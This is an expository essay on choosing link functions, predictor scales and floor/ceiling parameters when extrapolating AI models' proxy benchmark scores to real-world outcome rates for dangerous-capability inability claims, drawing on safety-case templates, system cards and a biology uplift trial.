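# Link functions and extrapolation from AI proxy scores to a capability threshold

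## Proxy scores, anchor studies and the inability threshold

Developers of large AI models test each new model for dangerous abilities. They sometimes conclude that a model could not help anyone cause harms such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid, even with every safeguard switched off. This conclusion is called an *inability claim*. Nobody can check it directly, because people can't be allowed to attempt the harm, and even a harmless imitation takes months and a laboratory. Developers therefore rely on quick tests that they can rerun on every model. A model's result on such a test is its *proxy score*.

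A low proxy score means little until someone relates scores to what happens when people using the model, or the model acting alone, try the dangerous task. The *outcome rate* is the share of attempts or participants that succeed at that task with a given model. The *threshold* is the outcome rate at which a model no longer counts as unable. A few expensive, realistic *anchor studies* each measure the outcome rate for one model, which fixes a point on a curve from proxy scores to outcome rates. The *candidate model*, about which the developer makes the claim, has no anchor study of its own, so the developer has to estimate its outcome rate from the curve.

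### The form of the argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the inability argument for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable; the nuclear and aviation industries also use them. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest such argument to make about AI. A developer could also argue that safeguards prevent a capable model from causing harm, or that the model will behave well without them, but both are harder to show.

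The template starts from a *risk model*, which consists of a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In the example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice, who is one tier up. Developers should pick the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities, on the reasoning that a system that fails at these will fail at harder ones.

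The developer then turns the risk model into *proxy tasks*. For hacking, these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string. The next step is the *evaluation setting*, in which the system may work alone, with some human oversight, or as an assistant to human participants. The *result* must show that the system does not raise the threat actor's performance on the proxy tasks to that of the higher tier. If it shows this for every risk model on the list, the *conclusion* is that conventional cyberattacks pose no unacceptable risk. Nobody can list the risk models for new kinds of attack, so the template relies on monitoring after release for those.

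The argument depends mostly on a step that Goemans and colleagues call substitution, which replaces a claim about real ability with a claim about a test. For example, a system that fails a suite of vulnerability-discovery tasks is poor at discovering vulnerabilities, provided that the suite and the test conditions represent the real world. They state this condition as a separate claim and expect developers to support it with expert opinion or baseline experiments.

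An inability threshold works as a yes-or-no test when a model fails nearly every task. If a model solves 40% of the tasks, the judgement is harder, because the developer has to know how much real-world success corresponds to that score. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold instead because they judged that nobody can yet evaluate a quantitative one reliably, and that tying test results to a number would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour" that the field lacks. Their warning is fair, but a developer who declares a score low enough has already assumed a relation between scores and outcomes, even if nobody has specified it.

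### A determination from November 2026

The AI developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the generally available Claude Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that the model stays below CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The system card for the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, defines this threshold (a system card is the report on a model's tests and safeguards that a developer publishes at release). A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team developing such weapons could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit.

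The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes part of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on research scenarios, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. But no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work.

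The evidence for Mythos 5.1 was of the same kind. Biology experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with it rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. No expert has yet given a model a 4, which represents a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also ran automated tests, including an RNA design challenge that 57 skilled people had taken for comparison.

None of these numbers is an outcome rate. A feasibility score is a grader's opinion of a written plan that nobody carried out. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion on CB-2 but reasonably asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The quoted results don't answer that question, because they show that the model improved but not how far it still is from the threshold.

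The lower threshold, CB-1, covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. Anthropic considers it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, so it no longer makes an inability claim for this threshold. It treats the model as having the ability and relies on safeguards.

Developers also tend to collect less of the most expensive evidence from one release to the next. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reserves the right to skip uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model, for models that do not push the frontier, since such trials would probably not change the assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 bases the CB-2 determination largely on the model's resemblance to Mythos 5.1. Its results differed only modestly from those of the older model, and it still had several of the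 weaknesses that had disqualified that model. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it means that most models are candidate models in the sense above, which their developers judge by comparison with another model.

### What it takes to measure an outcome rate

A randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts shows why anchor studies are scarce. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and attended 37 on average, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours in a biosafety laboratory.

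The work used harmless materials to imitate reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants got objectives but no protocols, so they had to work out the steps themselves and pick the right reagents from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completion of three tasks: keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, assembling two DNA plasmids without error, and producing a set quantity of a non-pathogenic virus.

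The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to an internet-only arm and 77 to an arm that also had the current language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. In the internet-only arm, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. All participants had already taken a four-hour course in using such models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

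Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate intervals for proportions, gives a range of about 2.0% to 12.6% for the completion rate with language models and about 2.8% to 14.5% without.

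To set their sample size, Hong and colleagues had assumed much higher completion rates of 18.8% in the internet arm and 40.4% with language models. A separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Finer measures suggest that the language models helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model arm succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet arm, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. A statistical model fitted afterwards to all the tasks together gave an estimated 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The lack of a significant difference in completion therefore doesn't show that the models had no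 effect, a distinction that matters when citing the trial to support an inability claim.

### One trial, one point

This work yields only one point on the curve. The point's height is the outcome rate, 5.2%, whose upper limit is about six times its lower limit.

The trial's horizontal position on the plot is also uncertain. Participants in the language-model arm switched freely among the products of three companies, and two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during the study. Each model has its own score on any given test. Some participants hardly used a model at all, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). To plot the trial, an analyst must choose one proxy score for this mixture, such as that of the best available model or an average weighted by use, and the choice shifts the point left or right.

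The height also depends on the conditions. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately, which makes success easier than in an unaided project. The participants were novices who had eight weeks and ordinary chat interfaces, and users with more skill or better tools might do better. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as a worst-case estimate.

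*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a proxy score can be used without a link function. In the study, novices answered hard biology questions and did computational work, with or without language models of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of that interval is just above the top of the interval for completion in the wet laboratory. The two ratios measure different things in different people, so comparing them is not a formal test, but a large gain on screen need not bring an equally large gain at the bench. The models working alone also often beat the novices who were using them, so a model's own benchmark score can overstate how well a novice would do with its help, even on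 the same questions.

Extrapolation requires a curve relating the proxy score to the outcome rate, and one anchor cannot determine it because infinitely many rising curves pass through a single point. A second anchor fixes the slope, but only after the analyst has chosen the curve's form through a *link function*, the transformation of the outcome rate that is assumed to change linearly with the score. Some published risk models have too few trials to fit a curve, so they take one from expert estimates.

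### Thresholds above the anchors and below them

Let f(s) be the outcome rate that the fitted curve gives for a model with proxy score s, and let T be the threshold. The *threshold score* S is the score at which the curve reaches the threshold, so f(S) = T. The inability claim for a candidate model with score c is that f(c) < T. If the curve rises throughout, this is equivalent to c < S, so the developer only has to compare the candidate's score with the threshold score.

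The comparison is only as reliable as S. *Extrapolation* means reading the curve at scores or outcome rates outside the range of the anchor studies. S often lies outside that range, and can be above or below it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the developer sets the threshold at 20% completion of the laboratory tasks, and every anchor study has found about 5%. No study has then observed the proxy score that corresponds to 20%, so the analyst must extrapolate the curve upward to estimate it. The candidate model is typically newer than the models in the anchor studies and scores higher, so its predicted completion rate is extrapolated too. The serious error is to use a curve that rises too slowly, because it sets the threshold score too high and leads the analyst to pass a model that is above the threshold.

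In other cases the tolerable rate is tiny. An attacker can run an AI agent many times cheaply, and at one success in 1,000 independent tries, 1,000 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the harm is grave enough, the threshold must be far below one in 1,000, which is too low for trials to measure. If none of 77 participants had succeeded, the true rate could still have been as high as 3.8% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 participants without a single success, about 20 times as many as in the whole trial by Hong and colleagues. Any anchor study with a measurable success rate will therefore sit above the threshold, and the analyst must extrapolate down to weaker models, for which success is rare. The more serious error is then a curve that drops toward zero too quickly, because it underestimates how often those models succeed.

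An anchor can be above or below the threshold. A measured rate of 5.2% is below a threshold of 20% and above one of 0.1%, but in both cases the measurement doesn't determine the shape of the curve between the anchor and the threshold. Better anchors would reduce the uncertainty about the measured points, but the extrapolation beyond them depends on the analyst's choice of curve. Anyone assessing an inability claim of this kind therefore has to ask how much of it rests on the anchor studies and how much on the chosen curve.

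## Linear, logistic and other links between score and outcome

An analyst fits a curve to the anchor studies using the equation g(p) = a + bx, where p is the outcome rate and x is the *predictor*, either the proxy score or a transformation of it. The link function g turns the curve into a straight line with intercept a and slope b. To predict the outcome rate for a candidate model, the analyst calculates z = a + bx from its score and applies the inverse of g to z.

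### Six common links

| Link | g(p) | Outcome rate p | What one more unit of x does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (linear) | p | z | adds b to the rate |
| Log | ln p | e^z | multiplies the rate by e^b |
| Logit | ln(p / (1 − p)) | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | multiplies the odds by e^b |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) | Φ(z) | moves the rate b standard deviations along a bell curve |
| Complementary log-log | ln(−ln(1 − p)) | 1 − exp(−e^z) | multiplies −ln(1 − p), an expected number of successes, by e^b |
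| Cauchy | tan(π(p − ½)) | ½ + arctan(z) / π | adds b to the tangent, which has no everyday meaning |

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve) that lies below z. The odds for a rate p are p / (1 − p), so a rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4.

The slope b means something different under each link, so slopes from fits with different links are not comparable. Suppose b is 0.1 per point of score and a model gains 10 points, so z rises by 1. Under the log link, the outcome rate rises by a factor of about 2.7, so the 5.2% rate that Hong and colleagues measured would become 14.1%. Under the logit link, the odds rise by that factor and the rate becomes 13.0%. These results are close because the odds and the rate are almost equal when success is rare. But from a starting rate of 50%, the logit link gives 73% and the log link gives 136%, which is impossible.

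The logit link produces the logistic curve, which is one of many S-shaped curves, although people often call all of them "logistic". Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that there are infinitely many candidates, because the cumulative distribution of any continuous random variable rises from 0 to 1 and can serve as the curve. Gündüz and Fokoué (2015), in *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions*, quote an old complaint by the mathematician William Feller. Many researchers had fitted logistic curves to human populations, bacterial colonies and the growth of railways, and treated the good fits as evidence of a law. Feller objected that "the logistic distribution plays no distinguished role whatever" and that normal and Cauchy curves fitted the same data as well or better.

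### Bounds, symmetry and tails

The links differ in whether their predictions stay between 0 and 100%, whether the curve is symmetric about 50%, and how fast the outcome rate falls in the lower tail. The table below compares the tails by scaling every curve so that a 10-point drop in the score takes the outcome rate from 50% to 10%. The last two columns show how many more points the score must drop for each further tenfold reduction in the rate.

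| Link | Between 0 and 100%? | Symmetric about 50%? | Points from 10% to 1% | Points from 1% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | no | yes | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Probit | yes | yes | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Logit | yes | yes | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Complementary log-log | yes | no | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| Log | can exceed 100% | no | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Cauchy | yes | yes | 93 | 931 |

A straight line soon reaches zero and then predicts negative rates. But its slope is easy to interpret, and it may do no harm in the middle of the range, where the sigmoids are also nearly straight.

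In the lower tail, the logit curve is almost an exponential, p ≈ e^z, so every tenfold reduction in p takes about the same number of points. The probit curve falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so each further tenfold reduction takes fewer points than the one before. The Cauchy curve falls only as 1 / (π|z|), so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many points as the one before. On a test scored from 0 to 100, an analyst who used this Cauchy curve would hardly ever conclude that a model's success rate is below 1%.

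A symmetric curve approaches 100% in the same way as it approaches 0%. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) notes that swapping successes and failures in the data changes only the signs of the coefficients in a logit fit. The complementary log-log curve approaches 100% faster than it approaches 0%. With the scaling in the table, it goes from 50% to 90% in 6.4 points. Swapping successes and failures turns this link into a different one, the log-log. Symmetry is a substantive assumption, because under a symmetric link the results of models that nearly always succeed help determine the predictions for models that nearly always fail.

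The choice of link hardly matters for many purposes, as statisticians often say, including predicting whether success is more likely than not. Ding simulated 100 yes-or-no outcomes from a logistic curve, fitted several links to them, and predicted success wherever the fitted rate exceeded 50%. The linear and logit fits each got 14 cases wrong, and the complementary log-log fit got 13 wrong. Gündüz and Fokoué prove that logit and probit always agree under this rule. However, few inability thresholds are near 50%, and Gündüz and Fokoué's plots show that the links agree near the centre but separate in the tails.

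Ding also calculated the largest vertical gap between the logistic curve and each of the others after the best rescaling. It is 0.9 percentage points for probit, 4.9 for Cauchy and 13.2 for complementary log-log. The complementary log-log figure overstates the difference, because Ding's rescaling changes only the slope. At z = 0 the complementary log-log curve is at 63% and the logistic at 50%, whatever the slope, and fitting the intercept as well would close part of this gap. The probit gap is negligible next to a rate of 50%, but it can be large relative to a low rate. Where the probit curve has fallen to 0.1%, the rescaled logistic curve is still at 0.5%, five times as high.

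*Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models*, by Koenker and Yoon, describes two families of links whose tails can be estimated from data instead of chosen in advance. The Gosset link uses Student's t distribution, whose degrees of freedom control the weight of the tails. One degree of freedom gives the Cauchy curve, and the curve approaches probit as the number grows. The Pregibon link has separate parameters for skewness and tails. Estimating these parameters takes plenty of data. If there are only two or three anchor studies, fitting a and b leaves no information for estimating them, so the analyst still has to choose the tail in advance.

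### Distributions of difficulty

Preferring one curve over another requires some idea of how attempts succeed and fail. Suppose each attempt at the harmful task has a difficulty and succeeds if the ability z exceeds it. The outcome rate is then the share of attempts with a difficulty below z, so the curve is the cumulative distribution of difficulties. This is the standard derivation of the links, and Ding gives it with a random error term in place of the difficulty.

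If difficulty follows a normal distribution, the result is the probit curve. A normal distribution is plausible when many small, independent influences add up, such as a participant's dexterity, the quality of the reagents and the clarity of the model's advice. To support this assumption, an analyst would need difficulty ratings for many attempts, especially the easiest ones, because those are the ones a weak model completes. For a threshold of 0.1%, the assumption has to hold for the easiest one in a thousand attempts, and a histogram that looks normal in the middle is weak evidence that it does.

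A Cauchy distribution of difficulty would mean that a few attempts are far easier than the rest. For example, a power company might have left a default password in place, or a supposed novice might have learned the method elsewhere. A success rate that barely falls as models get much weaker would be evidence for this distribution.

The logit curve results if difficulty follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with somewhat heavier tails. Ding also derives the curve without mentioning difficulty, by showing that the log-odds of success are exactly linear in the score if the scores of successful attempts and of failed attempts each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. An analyst could check this assumption by comparing the two distributions across many models, but a handful of anchor studies provides only a few different scores, so the derivation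 gives little support to a curve fitted to them.

If difficulties are spread evenly over some range, each additional point of ability adds the same number of successes, so the curve is a straight line, clipped at 0% below the range and at 100% above it. The research organisation Epoch AI starts from this picture in its work on combining benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assume that a model's accuracy rises roughly linearly with its capability unless the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy. They expect the transitions to be gradual, so they replace the clipped line with a sigmoid. A model's predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that reflects how widely task difficulty varies within the benchmark. They also note that benchmark scores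 have generally followed a rough sigmoid over time and as training compute increased.

The logistic function is thus a convenient approximation. Ho and colleagues compared it with a clipped line by fitting both to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The clipped line explained 86.8% of the variance and the logistic function 86.4%, while the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit, was slightly better for the logistic function. The choice makes little difference when estimating capabilities, but it can be decisive for a claim that a model is unable to do a task, because the clipped line gives every model below some capability a success rate of exactly zero and the logistic function never does.

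### Several routes or several steps

The complementary log-log link arises when an attacker can succeed in many independent ways and needs only one of them. If each way has a small chance of success, the number of successes follows a Poisson distribution with some mean m, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m). If the logarithm of m also rises linearly with the score, this chance follows the complementary log-log curve. The outcome rate is 4.9% when m is 0.05, 63% when m is 1, and 95% when m is 3.

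This model suits an AI agent that probes a large network for any usable weakness, but it depends critically on the routes being independent. If the agent lacks a skill that every route requires, 100 routes give it little more chance of success than one. A tester can check for independence by running the agent repeatedly and recording which route each success took. If a single run succeeds with probability q, n independent runs should produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. A much lower observed rate would show that the runs tend to fail together.

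The log-log link describes the opposite case, in which any one of many possible mistakes ruins the attempt. If the expected number of fatal mistakes is m, the chance of making none is e^(−m). The chance of success is then 5% with three expected mistakes, 0.25% with six and 0.0006% with twelve. If m doubles each time the score drops by a fixed amount, the outcome rate falls even faster than under probit. The ordinary log link describes a milder case, in which each lost point of score adds the same number of expected mistakes instead of multiplying them. An analyst could support the log link by showing that equal score differences between anchors correspond to equal ratios between their outcome rates.

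When the number of steps is known, the calculation is simpler. Suppose that a task has k steps, that the attempt fails if any step fails, and that the proxy score s is the chance of completing one step. If the steps are independent, the outcome rate is s multiplied by itself k times, or s^k. For a task of five steps:

| Success per step, s | Outcome rate, s^5 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 33% |
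| 0.90 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 77% |

Raising the score from 0.60 to 0.80 adds 25 percentage points to the outcome rate, and raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 44. A developer who fitted a straight line to only the weaker models' results would underestimate the stronger models' outcome rates. Taking logarithms gives ln p = k ln s, where p is the outcome rate, s is the score and k is the number of steps. This is a log link with ln s as the predictor and k as the slope. The same reasoning applied to task length gives constant-hazard curves for AI agents.

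Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this form to compare the best models with models trained on a small fixed budget. They treat accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, as the chance of completing one step, and estimate it from a sigmoid in the model's training loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text). They then raise it to the power of the number of steps to get the chance of completing the whole task. In this calculation, the best models keep their advantage for longer when a task has more steps. The calculation assumes that the share of questions answered correctly equals the chance of completing a practical step, which need not hold for laboratory work.

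The assumptions that steps are independent and that participants get no retries matter just as much. Suppose half the participants complete every step and the other half complete each step with probability 0.6. The average success rate per step is 0.8, but 54% finish all five steps, compared with 33% in the table. Retries have an even larger effect. If participants with a success rate of 0.6 can retry each failed step once, their success rate per step rises to 0.84 and their chance of finishing from 8% to 42%. To support s^k for a real task, an anchor study would have to record every participant's result at every step, including retries, and show that success at one step does not predict success at the next.

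### The scale of the predictor

The line a + bx is straight only in x, so the analyst must also choose the *predictor scale*, the form in which the proxy score enters the curve. The raw percentage is the obvious choice, but many analysts prefer log-odds, which spread out the scores near 0 and 100%. Improving from 90% to 99% on a test is a smaller gain than improving from 50% to 80% in raw points (9 versus 30) but a larger one in log-odds (2.4 versus 1.4).

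Using the log-odds of the proxy score instead of the raw score can change whether an inability claim holds. In an invented example, models that scored 50% and 80% on the proxy test had outcome rates of 5% and 10% in two anchor studies. The candidate model scores 95%, and the inability claim requires an outcome rate below 20%. A logit link with the raw score predicts 13.9%, which supports the claim. A probit link predicts 13.6% and a Cauchy link 19.1%, both still below the threshold. A logit link with the log-odds of the score predicts 20.5%, which is above it.

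In this example, the logit curve with the raw score as predictor gives an outcome rate of 1.5% for a model that scores zero and 15.5% for a model that scores 100%. Since no score can exceed 100%, the curve would put every model below the threshold, even one with a perfect score. With log-odds as the predictor, the curve runs from 0 to 100%. That does not make log-odds correct, but an analyst who uses raw percentages should calculate the predicted rate for a perfect score before relying on the curve.

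For AI agents, the proxy is often a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Analysts usually take its logarithm, so that a rise from one hour to two counts as much as a rise from eight to sixteen, which would count eight times as much on a raw scale. With a logit link, the odds of success are then proportional to a power of the time horizon, whereas with raw hours they would grow exponentially. Any claim about how fast a link's tail falls therefore holds only for a given predictor scale.

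Some data support using log-odds and the logarithm of the time horizon together. Ho and colleagues compared published time horizons with their own capability estimates, which are linearly related to the log-odds of benchmark scores. A straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon explained 85% of the variance, and each unit of capability multiplied the horizon by about 40. The log-odds of the score on one benchmark of graduate-level science questions, GPQA Diamond, explained 75%. Over the range of these models, the two scales would therefore give similar curves. However, both scales describe performance on tests, and the data do not show that the outcome rate of a dangerous task is linear in either.

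### A comparison of seven score scales

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, give the most direct comparison of scales for benchmark scores. They collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For each model, they hid a random half of the known scores and predicted the hidden scores from the rest of the data. They did this with every combination of seven transformations and twelve prediction methods.

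Their preferred method, BenchPress, first transforms all the scores. It then predicts a missing score from the model's average, the benchmark's average and a correction based on two underlying factors, and converts the result back to a percentage. The table gives the method's median error, as a percentage of the true score, for each transformation of a score s between 0 and 100.

| Transformation | Formula | Median error |
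|---|---|---|
| Logit | ln(s / (100 − s)) | 7.77% |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(s / 100) | 7.80% |
| Quantile | rank among the n models tested, divided by n + 1 | 8.00% |
| Identity | s | 8.25% |
| Arcsinh | arcsinh(s / 50) | 8.84% |
| Square root | √s | 8.95% |
| Log | ln(s + 1) | 9.68% |

The transformations that stretch both ends of the scale did best. The logarithm, which stretches low scores and compresses high ones, did worst. The gap between logit and probit is too small to matter, and even leaving the scores untransformed costs only half a percentage point. The prediction method has more influence: on the logit scale, simply predicting each benchmark's average gives an error of 15.56%. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the exercise in August 2026 with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, logit again came slightly ahead of probit. (They describe probit as having heavier tails than logit, but it is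 the other way round.)

The result is a fair reason to start with log-odds when both quantities are benchmark scores. It cannot separate the effect of the predictor scale from that of the link, since the same transformation applies to the known scores and the missing ones. The test is also about filling gaps, because each hidden score belonged to a model with other known scores, usually on a benchmark that similar models had taken. Its median error is insensitive to the few cases at the extremes. To predict a much stronger model's scores from weaker models alone, Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead recommend a scaling law fitted to a few measures of capability. A developer whose candidate model outscores every model in the anchor studies has to make this harder kind of prediction.

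## How floors and ceilings bend the curve

The logit and probit links run from 0 to 100%, but few tests or tasks use all of that range. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores about 25%. If the answer key contains mistakes, even a perfect model loses marks. Outcome rates have similar limits, because some people succeed without AI and others fail for reasons that no advice would fix.

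| Limit | Usual cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy floor | guessing | 25% with four options |
| Proxy ceiling | faulty test items | 95% if one item in 20 rejects correct answers |
| Outcome floor | success without AI | 6.6% in the internet arm of the trial by Hong and colleagues |
| Outcome ceiling | obstacles that AI does not remove | contaminated cell cultures, or a hacking target with no internet connection |

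An analyst who knows a proxy's floor and ceiling can easily correct for them. On the four-option test, a score of 40% is (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 20% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The outcome's floor and ceiling are harder to find because measuring them takes expensive studies.

### The four-parameter sigmoid

The usual way to include both limits is the four-parameter sigmoid:

y = c + (d − c) · σ(a + bx)

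Here y is the outcome rate, x is the predictor, c is the floor, d is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function. As before, a shifts the curve sideways and b sets its steepness. With c = 0 and d = 1, this is the ordinary logistic curve.

Five anchor studies are enough to estimate the four parameters only if they fall in the right places on the curve. Estimating c requires a model too weak to help anyone, or a control group working without AI. Estimating d requires models so strong that further improvement no longer raises the outcome rate, and estimating a and b requires at least two anchors on the slope in between. Five anchors at the bottom of the curve would leave a, b and d undetermined. Even a well-placed anchor gives only a rough value: if 62 of 77 participants succeeded with a model at the ceiling, the 95% interval for d would run from about 70% to 88%.

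Leaving out the floor can seriously overestimate the score at which models reach the threshold. Suppose that 5% of participants succeed without AI, and that models scoring 40 and 50 on the proxy raise the rate to 6% and 8%. An ordinary logistic curve through these two points reaches a threshold of 20% at a score of 84. With the 5% floor included, the curve reaches it at 66. The models' contribution triples between the two points, from one percentage point to three, but the ordinary curve includes the 5% baseline in that contribution, which makes the growth look slower. A developer using the ordinary curve would wrongly pass a candidate model that scores 75.

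A wrong ceiling can distort the curve too. In experiments on perception, psychologists plot the share of correct answers against the strength of a stimulus. People occasionally blink or lose concentration, and these lapses cause some mistakes however strong the stimulus is. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, give the example of an observer who answers 49 trials correctly at the strongest stimulus, then blinks on the 50th and guesses wrong. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, this single error cuts the fitted slope from 1.05 to 0.56 and moves the curve's midpoint from a stimulus strength of about 1.4 to 2.2. A curve that predicts nearly 100% makes any failure extremely unlikely, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to accommodate the error. When Wichmann and Hill let the lapse rate vary between 0 and 6%, the error hardly changed the slope.

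The same could happen in an anchor study of a strong model if a few participants failed because they fell ill. A curve with its ceiling fixed at 100% would then assign intermediate outcome rates to scores that are too high, which favours the inability claim.

Estimating the ceiling does not fully remove the bias. Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed the bias from assuming no lapses, but found that significant bias remained when the lapse rate was free to vary, as Wichmann and Hill recommend. Wichmann and Hill themselves warn that the fit can produce a misleadingly low ceiling if there are no data at high performance. A developer whose anchor studies all found low outcome rates has no such data.

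### Why low outcome rates do not determine the ceiling

Suppose the floor is zero, so the curve is y = d · σ(a + bx). When a + bx is well below zero, σ(a + bx) is almost equal to e^(a + bx), and therefore

y ≈ d · e^(a + bx) = (d · e^a) · e^(bx)

The ceiling d and the position a now appear only in the product d · e^a. Halving d and doubling e^a leaves the curve in this region unchanged. The analyst can therefore estimate b and the product from low outcome rates, but not d and a separately.

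For an example, write η for a + bx and compare two curves that agree in the lower tail.

| e^η | Ceiling 100%: e^η / (1 + e^η) | Ceiling 50%: e^η / (1 + 2e^η) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.98% |
| 0.05 | 4.76% | 4.55% |
| 0.25 | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 47.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50.0% |

Near an outcome rate of 5%, the curves differ by about 0.2 percentage points. An anchor study would need about 75,000 participants to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 4.76% from 4.55% at the usual significance level. Even a study that large would not show which curve is right, because a slightly different intercept removes the gap.

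In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) study the same problem in forecasts of epidemics, oil production and the spread of technologies. Their curves run over time, but the algebra is the same if a proxy score replaces time. They construct a family of sigmoids that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling. Below that point, curves with different ceilings coincide, so even unlimited data without noise could not separate them. Three exact points determine a logistic curve, but only because the analyst has assumed the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

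They also ran a simulation with five data points, all taken before the midpoint of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. Over 500 repetitions with random noise, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when the analyst knew the growth rate. These averages are less impressive than they look, because the analyst assumed at the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range whose average is already 1. Sandberg and colleagues add that the uncertainty in any single repetition is far larger than these averages suggest.

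Biologists have had the same trouble estimating the maximum size of a growing population. According to *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022), early data cannot determine it at all. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region even when the data extend to the middle of the growth period.

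Early estimates of a ceiling also tend to be about twice the current level, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating them as lower bounds. For anchors near 5%, the estimate would be about 10%. A developer who took that as the true ceiling would conclude that no model could cross a 20% threshold, however high its score.

The ceiling matters more when the threshold is higher. For a threshold of 0.1%, it is almost irrelevant. In the example above, both curves reach 20% at similar scores, but only one reaches 60%. When two logistic curves agree in the lower tail, the one with the higher ceiling gives the higher outcome rate at every score. For a developer whose anchors are all low, 100% is therefore the cautious choice of ceiling, and setting it lower requires evidence of a lasting obstacle.

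### What a saturated proxy hides

A ceiling on the proxy causes a different problem, because strong models then get almost the same score whatever their outcome rates. A simple model shows how much this can hide. Suppose that one ability θ drives both the proxy test and the real task, that both curves are logistic with equal slopes, and that the real task is harder by 3 units of log-odds. If D is the proxy's difficulty, s the proxy score and p the outcome rate, then

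ln(s / (1 − s)) = θ − D

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − D − 3

Subtracting one equation from the other removes θ and D. The log-odds of success on the real task equal the log-odds of the proxy score minus 3, so the odds of success on the real task are the odds on the proxy divided by e³ (about 20).

| Proxy score | Outcome rate | Rise in outcome rate per extra proxy point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.2 points |
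| 80% | 17% | 0.9 points |
| 90% | 31% | 2.4 points |
| 95% | 49% | 5.3 points |
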